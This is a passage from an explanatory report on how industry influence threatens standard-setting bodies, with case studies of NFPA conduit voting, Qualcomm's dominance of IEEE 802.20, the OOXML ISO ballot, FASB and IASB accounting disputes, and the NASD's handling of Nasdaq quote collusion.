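Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board of directors, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them. A jury later agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but found that it had "subverted" the process. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused Allied immunity from the antitrust claim by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that following an association's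 rules to the letter was no defence if the rules lacked adequate safeguards against bias. Justice White dissented, fearing that the ruling would make bodies like the NFPA less useful, since the people who understand a product best are mostly those who make and sell it.

Independence failed here on the four questions, because the vote overturned the panel's technical position and the voters who made the difference gave no reason. The steel makers may still have been partly right, since scientists had grounds to worry that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The 1984 code addressed the concern about tall buildings by allowing plastic conduit only in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which did not keep it out of every house.

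The NFPA now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days. A firm can no longer sign up voters in the weeks before a meeting, though it could still do so seven months ahead.

### Qualcomm and the 802.20 group

The IEEE, an engineers' association, produces the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards through its 802 committee. Engineers earn a vote in a working group by attending its meetings and are supposed to vote according to their own technical opinion. Technical decisions need 75% support.

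The 802.20 group was designing mobile broadband for people in fast-moving vehicles. Qualcomm, a chip and wireless company, had bought a developer of this technology and wanted the standard finished by the end of 2006 as an alternative to Mobile WiMAX, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*. Intel, the main complainant, also had a commercial stake in the outcome because it was a leading backer of WiMAX. According to the same article, several vendors, including Qualcomm, had earlier slowed the group down when they saw the technology as a threat.

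The 802.20 group took proposals from 26 September to 28 October 2005. By its January meeting in Hawaii, only one design remained for each of two modes of operation. Qualcomm backed one and shared the other with the Japanese firm Kyocera. Prakash (2006), a Qualcomm engineer, recorded the votes in *Draft Meeting Minutes, 802.20 Interim Meeting*. Intel's representatives asked for a delay until March and lost by 47 votes to 13. The group then confirmed the two designs by 55 to 14 and 54 to 14. Siavash Alamouti of Intel complained that a single entity seemed to control the majority, and that 20 or more consultants appeared to be voting as a block.

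Two Intel engineers appealed. Jerry Upton, the group's chair, replied that they did not allege any violation of the 802 committee's policies (Upton 2006, *Reply Brief to Appeal dated February 16, 2006*). The NFPA's directors had given Indian Head much the same answer, but the IEEE's leaders interpreted their rules more broadly. In May, Steve Mills, chair of the IEEE's standards board, warned that members' disclosures of their affiliations were "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated (Mills 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). The board suspended the group on 8 June. Mills cited the unusual level of conflict and a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance (Mills 2006, *Status of 802.20*). Upton disclosed that month that he was a consultant for Qualcomm, according to *A Battle Royale* (Urgent Communications 2006), although the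 January minutes had already listed Qualcomm beside his own consultancy.

In September the IEEE removed the group's officers, ended its ballots and put it under members of the 802 executive committee who had no conflict of interest. It also tightened the disclosure rule and set out the new one in a letter to members. People now counted as affiliated with anyone who had requested, paid for or otherwise sponsored their participation, and they had to name the ultimate parent company. Members bound by a confidentiality agreement still had to disclose, and those who could not get a waiver from their client lost their vote.

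The new forms supported part of Intel's complaint. In the November list, published in *Draft Meeting Minutes, 802.20 Plenary Meeting* (Ho Sang, 2006), ten people who worked for themselves or for other firms declared an affiliation with Qualcomm. According to the roll call in the January minutes, nine of the ten had voted against a motion to annul one of the confirmation votes, and Upton had abstained. Another 13 of the 53 votes against the motion came from people whom the January list already linked to Qualcomm. Six came from Kyocera, and seven from one consulting firm. The 13 people who voted to annul came from ten organisations.

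The confirmation vote itself was by written ballot, and the minutes give only totals. If the 22 people linked to Qualcomm in the roll call had all voted for its design, the result would depend on how one counted them:

| Way of counting | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the IEEE counted it | 55 | 14 | 79.7% |
| Without the nine whose link emerged later | 46 | 14 | 76.7% |
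| With all 22 sharing one vote | 34 | 14 | 70.8% |

The design would still have cleared 75% without the nine votes from people with hidden affiliations. It would have failed only if Qualcomm's own employees had also been counted as one voter. Disclosure alone would therefore not have changed the result, since the IEEE's rules let a company send as many engineers as it liked.

Arnold Greenspan, the new chair of the IEEE 802.20 group, told members in November 2006 that a firm could dominate by holding the 75% of votes needed to pass a standard or the slightly more than 25% needed to block one. He promised to expel anyone found to be one of the "mindless hand puppets" of others. Eight months later, the executive committee members overseeing the group gave each company or other entity a single vote. The group then agreed unanimously to send its draft to a ballot, according to Microwave Journal's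 *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20*.

For the wider ballot that followed, IEEE's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure* gave one vote each to 51 companies and public agencies and 15 universities. Another 33 entries, mostly consultants, shared a single vote, along with a Canadian electricity utility and someone listed as unemployed and retired. If anyone in a bloc objected and gave a reason, the whole bloc counted as opposed. This made hiring consultants as extra votes nearly useless, but it also left genuinely independent experts with about a thirtieth of a vote each. The IEEE had reason to be suspicious, because its investigators had ended up moving every person out of the bloc for independents it first set up in the working group.

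When each company votes as a unit, someone still has to decide which companies are separate. The IEEE treated one firm as another's parent only if the first held more than half of the second's voting shares. By that test, Google and Anthropic would each have a vote, even though Google owns a stake in Anthropic.

The IEEE saw company voting as an emergency measure. After it approved the 802.20 standard, its executive committee voted nine to none to restore individual voting (Gilb, *Ballot results, UC-EC motion to return 802.20 to normal operation*). The standard kept the Qualcomm and Kyocera designs, and the 802.20 group went into hibernation in 2011 for lack of activity. Nobody can say whether the designs were worse than the alternatives, because the one-month deadline left no complete rival to compare them with.

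### Office Open XML

Each country's standards institute has one vote at ISO, so a firm that wants to influence the result has to win over the institutes one at a time. Microsoft's Office Open XML, the file format that Word and Excel have used since 2007, tested this system. Ecma, an industry association, adopted the format and submitted it to ISO and the IEC on a fast track that gave countries five months to assess about 6,000 pages. ISO already had a standard for office documents, which Microsoft's competitors supported. Google (2007) objected that the review was too short and that the format relied on undocumented features and other Microsoft formats.

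Approval required at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the joint committee on information technology to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all voting countries to be against. EDRi's *OOXML* counted 104 eligible countries, 41 of them participating members. A country could become a participating member to have its vote count towards the two-thirds majority. Eleven did so at the last minute, according to Edge's *OOXML loses a battle* (2007).

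The best-documented dispute was in Sweden, where companies could join the national committee and vote on the country's position. eWeek's *Expert* reported that 23 new companies, all Microsoft partners, joined at the closing meeting. Microsoft admitted that it had asked its Swedish partners for support. It was also reported to have offered incentives, but a Microsoft manager said the company had withdrawn them because they were against its policy, according to Linux Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*.

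The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, according to its statement, reproduced in Techrights' *Sweden's Vote on OOXML Nullified Due to That So-called ”Bribery” Incident* (2007). Each participant was allowed only one vote. Enforcing that rule would not prevent firms from joining on the day of a decision, as 23 had done. There was no time for another meeting, so Sweden abstained.

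Opponents reported similar trouble elsewhere. EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) described Microsoft partners joining the Swiss committee shortly before its vote, and FFII (2007) complained that the Portuguese committee had turned away Microsoft's competitors for lack of chairs. Both groups were campaigning against the format, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the Swedish institute's own statement.

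The first ballot failed in September 2007. Only 53% of the participating countries' votes were in favour, against the 67% required, and 26% of all votes were against. After a meeting in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with their 3,500 comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes. After the changes, 75% of the participating countries' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were against, as ISO (2008) announced.

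The four questions remain open in this case. The first ballot gave ISO a position, and the result then moved towards Microsoft. The shift had technical reasons, because the Geneva meeting had changed the text. It separated a "strict" version of the format from a "transitional" one that kept features of older Microsoft files. But delegates had only five days and settled most of the changes in one written vote without discussing each one. Microsoft's programs also kept saving files in the transitional version by default, so most people did not use the cleaner, strict version that had won some countries over.

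Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. An ISO committee took over maintenance of the format, so Ecma and Microsoft could not revise the standard by themselves. National institutes still decide who can join their committees and how soon new members may vote.

### Votes weighted by turnover

ETSI, which published the weakened variant of TLS 1.3 after the IETF refused it, gives larger companies more votes, so they have no need to pack its meetings. Each member has between 1 and 45 votes, depending on its turnover in electronic communications, and a proposal needs 71% support to pass a formal vote. If ten of the largest firms and a hundred of the smallest voted, the large firms would hold 450 of the 550 votes, or 82%, and could pass a proposal that every small firm opposed.

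The European Commission complained in February 2022 that this system gave some multinational companies more votes than the organisations representing whole groups of stakeholders. The EU amended its standardisation law that December. Since July 2023, only delegates of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, which projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the result. National bodies already had the final vote on ETSI's formal European standards, so the amendment mainly changed the earlier decisions, where companies had been able to keep a subject off the agenda. Companies still write much of the text. The amendment would not have stopped ETSI's TLS variant, because the Commission had not asked for it.

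CEN, like ISO, votes by national delegation. In CEN's final ballot, larger countries' votes count for more. Its members will vote this way on the standards for the AI Act. A company that wants to sway one of those votes would have to do so inside the national committees, as Microsoft's partners tried to do in Sweden.

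## Accounting boards kept apart from fundraising

At both the FASB and the IASB, only the salaried members of a small board vote on accounting rules, so a company that dislikes a proposal cannot enrol extra voters, as the steel makers did at the NFPA. A separate group of trustees raises the money and appoints the board members but has no say in what a standard requires. This separation is a *firewall*, a formal barrier between the people who raise money or represent payers and the people who make technical decisions. Board members therefore never have to ask for contributions from the companies whose objections they weigh.

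### How the firewall works

Until 1973 the Accounting Principles Board wrote American accounting rules. Its members were volunteers who kept their jobs in audit firms or industry, and critics doubted their independence, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. The FASB, which replaced the board, had seven members, all full-time employees chosen by the trustees of the new Financial Accounting Foundation. The IASB adopted much the same design in 2001.

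The IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021) separates fundraising from standard-setting. The foundation's 22 trustees arrange the financing, approve the budget and appoint the IASB's members. They can dismiss a member for poor performance or misbehaviour, and they check that the board has followed its procedures. They may discuss the board's agenda but not decide it, and they must stay out of technical matters. Nobody can be both a trustee and a board member. The board meets in public, publishes every proposed standard for comment, and publishes the reasons of members who dissent.

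The table compares this with the arrangements at the FASB, most of which come from the FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011).

| | FASB | IASB |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven, all full-time | Normally 14, of whom up to three may be part-time |
| Terms | Up to two of five years; the chair now serves one of seven | Five years, renewable up to a total of ten |
| Former employers | Limits on money owed either way and on promises of a future job | Full-time members must end all employment and keep no right to return |
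| Votes to issue a standard | Four of seven | Nine of 14, or eight if the board has 13 members or fewer |
| Public comment | Usually 60 days or more for a major change; under 15 days only after consulting the trustees | Below the normal minimum only if 75% of trustees agree, and never skipped |
| Agenda | Majority vote of the board in public | The board, after consulting the trustees and, every five years, the public |
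| Staff | Hired by the chair | Executive Director appointed by the trustees, who consult the boards' chairs |

Both boards deal with members' ties to former employers mainly by having them cut those ties, rather than by imposing a cooling-off period, a fixed wait between one job and the next. The FASB is stricter about personal investments. Candidates for its chair in 2026 faced the possibility of having to sell shares in individual companies before starting, according to Lugo's *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*. The IASB generally relies on disclosure and recusal.

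Some people involved in setting standards keep ties to other employers. Part-time IASB members can keep other work if they show that they remain independent. Some of the FASB's technical staff are fellows who serve for about two years and expect to return to the employers that sponsored them. The fellows have no vote, but the board bases its decisions on its staff's research and analysis.

Pressure could also come through the trustees. When the Foundation began in 1972, the plan was for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the auditors' professional body, to appoint them, with other professional groups able to nominate candidates. According to Polley's *From the President's Desk*, the Foundation loosened this control by adding seats for investors and the public after the SEC's chair asked for them in 1996, and by giving the trustees the final say over their own successors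 in 2008. People from paying firms still serve. In 2023 a co-chair of the committee that reviews complaints about the FASB's procedures was also the US chair of the audit firm PwC, according to Accounting Today's *FAF makes it easier to complain about FASB, GASB*. The committee refuses complaints about the outcome of the board's process.

Trustees can't change a standard, but they can decide whether the board members who write it keep their jobs. A member who hopes for a second term has some reason to care what the trustees think, and the trustees have to think about income. The chair doesn't have this incentive because the post is limited to a single seven-year term. *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Salo, the current vice chair, will be chair from July 2027 to June 2034.

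The trustees have repeatedly changed the number of votes the FASB needs to pass a standard. According to the SEC Historical Society, it began at five of seven, fell to four in 1977, returned to five in 1991 to slow controversial standards, and fell to four again in 2002. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2002) gave efficiency as the reason for the last change. A higher threshold protects existing rules. When a standard needs five votes, companies must win over three members to block a new standard but five to loosen an old one. When it needs four, they must win over four members in either case.

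### Stock options in 1994

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares in the company later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Under a rule from 1972, the cost of an option was the difference between those two prices. A company that granted options on 1,000 shares at $20 when the shares traded at $20 therefore reported no expense, even though its employees valued the options.

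In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of employee stock options and charge it against profit. If the options run for five years, interest rates are 4% and the share price typically swings by 40% a year, the Black–Scholes formula values each option at about $8.24. A company that granted 1,000 of them would charge $8,240 over the period that employees had to work to earn them.

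*Stock Options* (Lyke and Shorter, 2005), a briefing for Congress, summarises the technical arguments against recording stock options as an expense. Opponents said that shareholders bear the cost because their stake shrinks, that the company uses up no asset, and that estimates of the options' value are too uncertain to belong in the accounts. The FASB replied that investors already widely used the models behind these estimates and that an expense of zero was certainly wrong.

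Most of the campaign was about the economy. A memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 warned employees that "7 FASB Bureaucrats" threatened their security, according to the SEC Historical Society. The six largest audit firms raised concerns about the charge in a joint letter. The board received more than 700 comment letters, most of them hostile. The Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to stop, and Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill that would have made the SEC redo the whole process of setting the standard. Dennis Beresford, then the FASB's chair, later told CFO magazine that the bill would effectively have put the board out of business. Business leaders and politicians also threatened the board's funding, CFO reported in another article. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, had supported the board but advised it not to risk its future.

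The board gave way. Statement 123, issued in October 1995, let companies report the cost of stock options in a footnote, and nearly all of them did. Two of the seven members dissented, leaving exactly the five votes then required. One more dissent would have blocked the compromise and left the 1972 rule in place, without the new footnote.

On the four questions, this is an unusually clear failure. The board had published a position, moved towards what the companies wanted, and adopted its original position ten years later. It wrote in the standard itself that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards-setting in the private sector" (quoted in Accounting Today's *The Spirit of Accounting*). This happened without anyone breaching the firewall between the board and fundraising, because the companies complained to Congress, which could abolish the board's role whether or not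 its members ever met a donor.

### Stock options in 2004

In 2003 the FASB voted seven to none to require the expense, and opponents went back to Congress. One bill would have imposed a three-year moratorium. On 20 July 2004 the House passed a different bill by 312 votes to 111. Republicans supported it 197 to 22 and Democrats 115 to 88, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*.

The bill, which looked like a compromise, would have made companies record an expense only for options granted to their top five officers, according to IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004). Companies would also have had to leave share-price volatility out of the calculation. Volatility accounts for most of an option's value, since the holder gains if the price rises and doesn't have to buy the shares if it falls. Without it, the $8.24 option in the example would count as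 $3.63. The bill would also have delayed the rule for at least a year while two government departments studied its economic effects.

The Senate did not take up the bill. Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had already said he would deny a similar bill a hearing because lawmakers should stay out of the FASB's affairs. The board issued the rule on 16 December 2004. Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate* reported that the vote was unanimous, and the SEC's chief accountant welcomed the standard the same day.

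Companies won more time to apply the new accounting, but they still had to adopt it. The FASB had proposed that public companies start with periods beginning after 15 December 2004, but it delayed this by six months under pressure from industry, CFO reported. In April 2005 the SEC let companies wait until their next full financial year. A company whose year began in January therefore started in 2006, a year later than the board first intended.

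Much had changed since 1994:

| | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| FASB's income | About a third from voluntary gifts | Compulsory fee on listed companies, no gifts |
| SEC | Chair advised retreat | Chair and staff backed the rule |
| Congress | Senate resolution against the rule; threat to redo the standard-setting process | House bill against the rule; Senate committee chair opposed to interference |
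| Large audit firms | Joint letter against | Several in favour, including Ernst & Young |
| Companies | Almost no support | 753 already charging the expense or planning to |
| IASB | No rule | Rule adopted in February 2004 |
| Recent scandals | None on this scale | Enron and others |

The two cases differ in seven ways, so comparing them cannot show which differences mattered. Several of these differences are also connected. Enron's collapse led to the compulsory fee and also made companies keener to show investors that they had nothing to hide. Some of the 753 firms acted because they expected the FASB to win, so their support was partly a result of the board's resolve.

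The fee is probably not the main cause. The board changed course in 1994 under threat of abolition, which a compulsory fee does not prevent. Beresford even feared that the fee had left the board more exposed to politicians. The SEC's position looks more important, because Levitt's advice to retreat left the board with almost no allies. Levitt later called that advice "the biggest mistake I made" at the SEC. The financial crisis helps to separate the causes because it provides a third case, in which the fee was in place and the politics were hostile.

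### Europe's banks in October 2008

The IASB's rules required banks to show bonds held for trading at their market price and report any fall as a loss. Banks could carry most loans at cost, reduced only when borrowers got into trouble. The rules barred banks from moving a bond out of the trading category after buying it, so that managers could not wait to see which bonds fell and then hide the losses.

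When market prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European banks and governments complained that American rules allowed banks to move financial assets out of the fair-value category in rare circumstances, while the international standard banned it, putting Europe's banks at a disadvantage. The European Commission prepared to strike the ban from the EU's version of the standard, but the IASB removed it first, on 13 October. With its trustees' approval, the IASB published no draft and invited no comments. The EU adopted the change two days later.

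Banks that acted before November could also backdate a transfer to 1 July. A bank could transfer a bond at its July value of €100 even if it had fallen to €80 by the end of September, which kept the €20 loss out of the quarter's profit. Deutsche Bank transferred assets worth €24.9 billion and avoided €845 million of write-downs. Without the transfers, its pre-tax profit of €93 million for the quarter would have been a loss of about €750 million.

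Peter Fiechter's *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (2011) examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks and found that about a third had used the option. Those banks reported significantly higher profits and regulatory capital than they would have without it. The comparison is fairly direct because the amendment required banks to disclose the losses they had left out. It shows how much the change helped banks' accounts, but it does not show whether the change prevented a panic, which was the governments' main argument for it.

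David Tweedie, the IASB's chair, told a British parliamentary committee the following month that he had considered resigning. He defended the amendment by saying that the Commission's alternative would have been worse, because it would have let banks move assets without the disclosures. Two board members had voted against the amendment. One of them, James Leisenring, had also been one of the two FASB members who held out over stock options. The dissenters argued that the change did not even put European and American banks on the same footing, because the two sets of rules still measured losses on the transferred assets differently.

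The IASB's independence failed here. It abandoned a long-standing position within days and gave parity with American rules as the reason. Parity might explain allowing future transfers of assets, but it can't explain the backdating.

Keeping the board apart from fundraising gave no protection in 2008, because the trustees, who raise the money, agreed to suspend the board's procedures. They have since tightened the rule. Under the current version, shown in the table, 75% of the trustees can shorten a comment period, but nobody can abolish it. In 2008 this rule might have led to a consultation of a few days, but the Commission could still have rewritten the EU's version of the standard by itself.

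### America's banks in March 2009

The FASB faced a similar demand five months later. On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned FASB chair Robert Herz about fair value accounting. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the subcommittee, warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not, and Herz agreed to produce new guidance within three weeks. The board published its proposals within days, closed comments on 1 April and voted on 2 April.

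Part of the package gave banks more room to use their own estimates when a market had almost stopped trading. Another part covered bonds that a bank did not hold for trading and that had lost value for more than a short time. Banks previously had to deduct the whole fall in value from profit. Under the new rule, a bank that did not plan to sell the bond deducted from profit only the part that reflected the borrower's weaker ability to pay. If a bond had fallen from $100 to $70 and the bank expected to lose $5 in missed payments, the loss deducted from its profit dropped from $30 to $5.

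That second change passed by three votes to two. The board had only five members because the trustees had decided the year before to shrink it. They had considered requiring four votes but kept a simple majority because they feared that a single member could stall a rule, according to CFO's *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008). The change would have failed under a four-vote requirement. The trustees restored the board to seven members two years after the cut.

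Banks had lobbied hard for the hearing. The Wall Street Journal later counted 31 financial firms and trade groups that had worked together on the issue. The $27.6 million that the paper said they spent on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009 also covered other subjects, and none of it went to the FASB.

The FASB had a better technical case than the IASB. In December 2008, SEC staff finished a study for Congress that recommended keeping fair value accounting but improving the guidance for inactive markets and the treatment of lasting losses. Outsiders could therefore trace the changes to an earlier document that banks had not written. But the board voted a day after comments closed, leaving almost no time to weigh them, and two of its five members thought the impairment rule was wrong. On the four questions, the result is uncertain but leans towards failure.

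The third case, in 2009, weakens the idea that the compulsory fee had protected the stock option rule, because the same fee was in place and the board gave way within three weeks. Public anger also seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since voters were at least as angry with banks in 2009 as they had been with Enron. The difference may be that legislators in 2009 feared for the whole banking system, and nobody powerful at the SEC or in the Senate would side with the board against them.

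In May 2010 the FASB took the opposite approach and proposed carrying most bank loans at fair value. It received more than 2,800 comment letters, most of them opposed, and dropped the idea in January 2011. This time companies used the ordinary consultation, so it is harder to tell whether the board was persuaded or gave in to pressure. Banks made a serious argument that market prices give investors little information about a loan the bank will hold until repayment, but they would have made it even if it were weak.

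### Statistical studies

Disputes that reach the newspapers are unusual, so researchers have looked for influence across larger sets of firms and standards. Karthik Ramanna's *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (2008) examines the rules on company mergers. When one company buys another for $10 billion and the target's identifiable net assets are worth $2 billion, the other $8 billion is *goodwill*. In the 1990s many companies avoided recording goodwill by "pooling", which meant adding the two companies' accounts together at their old values. In 1999 the FASB proposed banning pooling and making companies deduct goodwill from profit over at most 20 years, which would be at least $400 million a year in this example.

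Companies that made many acquisitions protested to Congress. Cisco's controller told a Senate hearing that the proposal would "stifle technology development", CFO reported. In 2001 the board banned pooling but dropped the yearly deduction. Companies would instead write goodwill down only when managers judged, relying heavily on their own estimates, that it had lost value. Until then, the $400 million yearly deduction would be zero.

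Ramanna found that political donations from companies that favoured pooling were linked to the members of Congress who pressed the FASB on the subject. Companies' support for the replacement rule also rose with the amount of discretion it would give their managers. This pattern fits a trade in which the board got its ban and the companies got a flexible test, but it is only a correlation. Companies tend to give to legislators who already agree with them or who represent the places where they employ people, and the board argued on technical grounds that goodwill does not wear out on a fixed schedule. Ramanna does identify a way for company money to influence the board through legislators, which no firewall covers.

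In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013), Abigail Allen and Ramanna tested whether members' earlier careers predict the standards that the board proposes. They studied proposals from roughly the FASB's first three decades and used comment letters from the largest audit firms to judge whether each would make accounts more relevant to investors or less reliable. When more members had worked in financial services, the board tended to propose standards that the auditors saw as more relevant and less reliable, partly because it proposed using fair value more often. The result held when they removed any single member from the data.

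The auditors' letters are an imperfect measure, since a firm that fears lawsuits has its own reasons to call an estimate unreliable. The result also doesn't mean that former bankers did what banks wanted. Members with a financial background had favoured fair value, which banks were fighting in 2008 and 2009. Allen and Ramanna's finding is closer to the cultural influence that Carpenter and Moss discuss. The firewall ends a member's salary, pension and share ties to an old employer, but members keep the professional habits of a 30-year career, and the trustees decide whose habits reach the board when they appoint its members. Jones, the current FASB chair, spent more than three decades at Ernst & Young, and Salo was a partner at KPMG.

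### A smaller IASB

The FASB held firm in 2025 when a House committee threatened its fee over tax disclosure. The IASB's shortage of money has affected the board through decisions its trustees are entitled to make, including the plan to cut it to ten members. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed changing its constitution so that the IASB and its sister board for sustainability would each have eight to 12 members instead of 14.

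The voting rules have to change as well. The present rule requires eight votes on any board of 13 or fewer, so a board of eight could act only unanimously. The trustees propose a simple majority plus one:

| Board size | Votes needed now | Members who can block now | Votes needed under the proposal | Members who could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 6 | Outside the proposed range | – |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
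| 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The trustees describe this as keeping the existing threshold, which is roughly true as a proportion. But it takes six members to block a standard on a full board today, and would take only four on a board of ten. An industry that wants to keep an old rule would have fewer members to persuade, and each appointment by the trustees would matter more.

The voting rule also affects a less obvious safeguard, the Foundation handbook's ban on board members discussing technical matters privately in a group large enough to block a standard. With ten members, the largest private group allowed would be two people under the present voting rule and three under the proposed one. The trustees said the present rule would limit efficient collaboration, and suggested that their oversight committee could consider relaxing the restriction on private meetings. Relaxing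 it would make it harder for outsiders to see how members reach their decisions.

The trustees also acknowledged that fewer countries would have a national on each board, but argued that advisory groups, the two boards taken together and the trustees' own links with governments would make up for this. Comments on the proposal closed on 16 November 2026.

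## Separating the regulator from the trade association in US brokerage

The accounting boards have kept fundraising apart from rule-writing since their founding, but American stockbrokers spent nearly sixty years under a regulator without that separation. Brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, in 1939 under a law that let them police their own trade outside the stock exchanges. After opening the Nasdaq stock market in 1971, the NASD owned a market, represented the dealers who earned their living there, and disciplined them. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its Board of Governors.

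### The missing eighths

Customers on Nasdaq traded with *market makers*, dealers who stand ready to buy a share at one price (the bid) and sell it at a higher one (the ask). Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The *inside spread* is the gap between the best bid and the best ask in the market, which is what a customer loses by buying a share and immediately selling it.

Suppose, as in an example from the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, that three dealers quote bids and asks of $20.00 and $20.75, $20.25 and $21.00, and $20.50 and $21.25. Each dealer's own spread is 75 cents, but the inside spread, from the best bid of $20.50 to the best ask of $20.75, is 25 cents. If the first dealer cut its ask by an eighth, to $20.625, the inside spread would halve, and the cost to a customer trading 1,000 shares would fall from $250 to $125. Dealers usually filled their own customers' orders at the inside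 prices, even when another firm was quoting them, so one dealer's better quote cut the profits of every dealer in the stock.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers were competing freely, about half of their quotes should have ended in an odd eighth, such as $20.125 or $20.375. For 70 of the stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used these quotes, which kept the inside spread at 25 cents or more. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

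Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on the 27th, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) disputed the collusion theory, arguing that each stock's economic characteristics explained which fractions dealers used. It also pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whatever price it is quoting. A dealer gains little from a better quote if the orders are already promised elsewhere. But the characteristics of Microsoft's shares can hardly have changed overnight in May 1994. The SEC also found that the same dealers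 used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, a private trading system where their quotes did not affect the prices they owed the public.

The SEC's investigators had evidence that economists lacked. They subpoenaed thousands of hours of recorded calls from traders' telephone lines and took testimony about a convention that a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more should quote only in even eighths. Traders who broke it received angry calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought the practice could harm investors without one.

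### What the NASD knew

The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the convention in June 1990, with staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments present. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect calls asking why. The committee, which consisted largely of market makers, decided that the matter was "internal" and best left to a traders' association in New York.

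Two years later a senior NASD executive studied the spreads and reported to top management that dealers were putting pressure on anyone who narrowed them. The executive recommended protecting those dealers from harassment, but management took no action on the harassment. When *Forbes* described the calls in August 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." After the 1994 study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding. The SEC found that one of the NASD's contracts with an outside economist let the NASD block publication for $1,000.

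When a standards body neglects a subject its funders dislike, there is usually no record of what it would otherwise have done. The 1992 memo provides one, because it shows that NASD staff had a position, which management shelved without anyone giving a technical reason. Independence failed even though no member threatened to withhold money. The NASD had a commercial interest in narrower spreads, because it feared losing company listings to the New York Stock Exchange. But that interest led it to treat the spreads as a marketing problem, so it urged dealers to quote better prices without investigating why they would not.

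The pattern extended to discipline. District committees of NASD members decided whether staff could bring a case, and then judged it. They were quicker to act against small firms whose customers used an automatic order system disliked by market makers than against market makers who refused to trade at their own quoted prices. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases over such refusals against the larger firms, those that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought 13 in 1995, after the SEC had started asking questions. One executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by calling it good service to "our market maker customers".

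### The 1996 split

In November 1994, the NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review its governance. The committee reported in September 1995 that the NASD's structure blurred the line between regulating brokers and running a market. It recommended putting the two jobs into separate subsidiaries, with public members holding at least half the seats on each board. It also concluded that the disciplinary system "works well, albeit not perfectly, and is not deliberately biased", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The NASD had excluded matters under SEC investigation from the committee's mandate. Eleven months after the committee's report, the SEC found that market makers had exerted undue influence over the disciplinary process.

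The reorganisation came in January 1996, before the SEC had finished. The SEC Historical Society describes the new structure as a parent company with two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and Nasdaq. In August the SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings and promised further changes:

| | Before 1996 | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| NASD board | Member firms guaranteed a majority | Non-industry majority |
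| Market and regulation | One organisation | Two subsidiaries, each board half non-industry |
| Who decides to bring a case | Committees of members | Professional staff |
| Who presides at hearings | Members | Hearing officers with legal training |
| Who outvotes whom on a hearing panel | Members only | Industry members still the majority |

The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including a record of every order from receipt to execution. That record may have mattered as much as the new boards, because it made it much harder for dealers to hide late or coordinated trades.

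The reforms did not end the old habits at once. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied quotes after the SEC had also changed its trading rules. They found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, as would be expected if they still feared retaliation. The split also left NASD Regulation without some of the information Nasdaq held. In February 2005 the SEC criticised Nasdaq for failing to pass on its staff's observations to NASD Regulation, which it was paying to police the market. The NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq in stages and completed the sale in 2006, so the market and the dealers' regulator no longer had the same owner.

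### FINRA's board and composition drift

On 30 July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the result was FINRA. According to the SEC (2008), the first board had 11 public governors, ten from the industry and two chief executives. The by-laws, in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, now allow 16 to 25 governors and require the public ones to outnumber those from the industry. In 2017 the board had 24 members:

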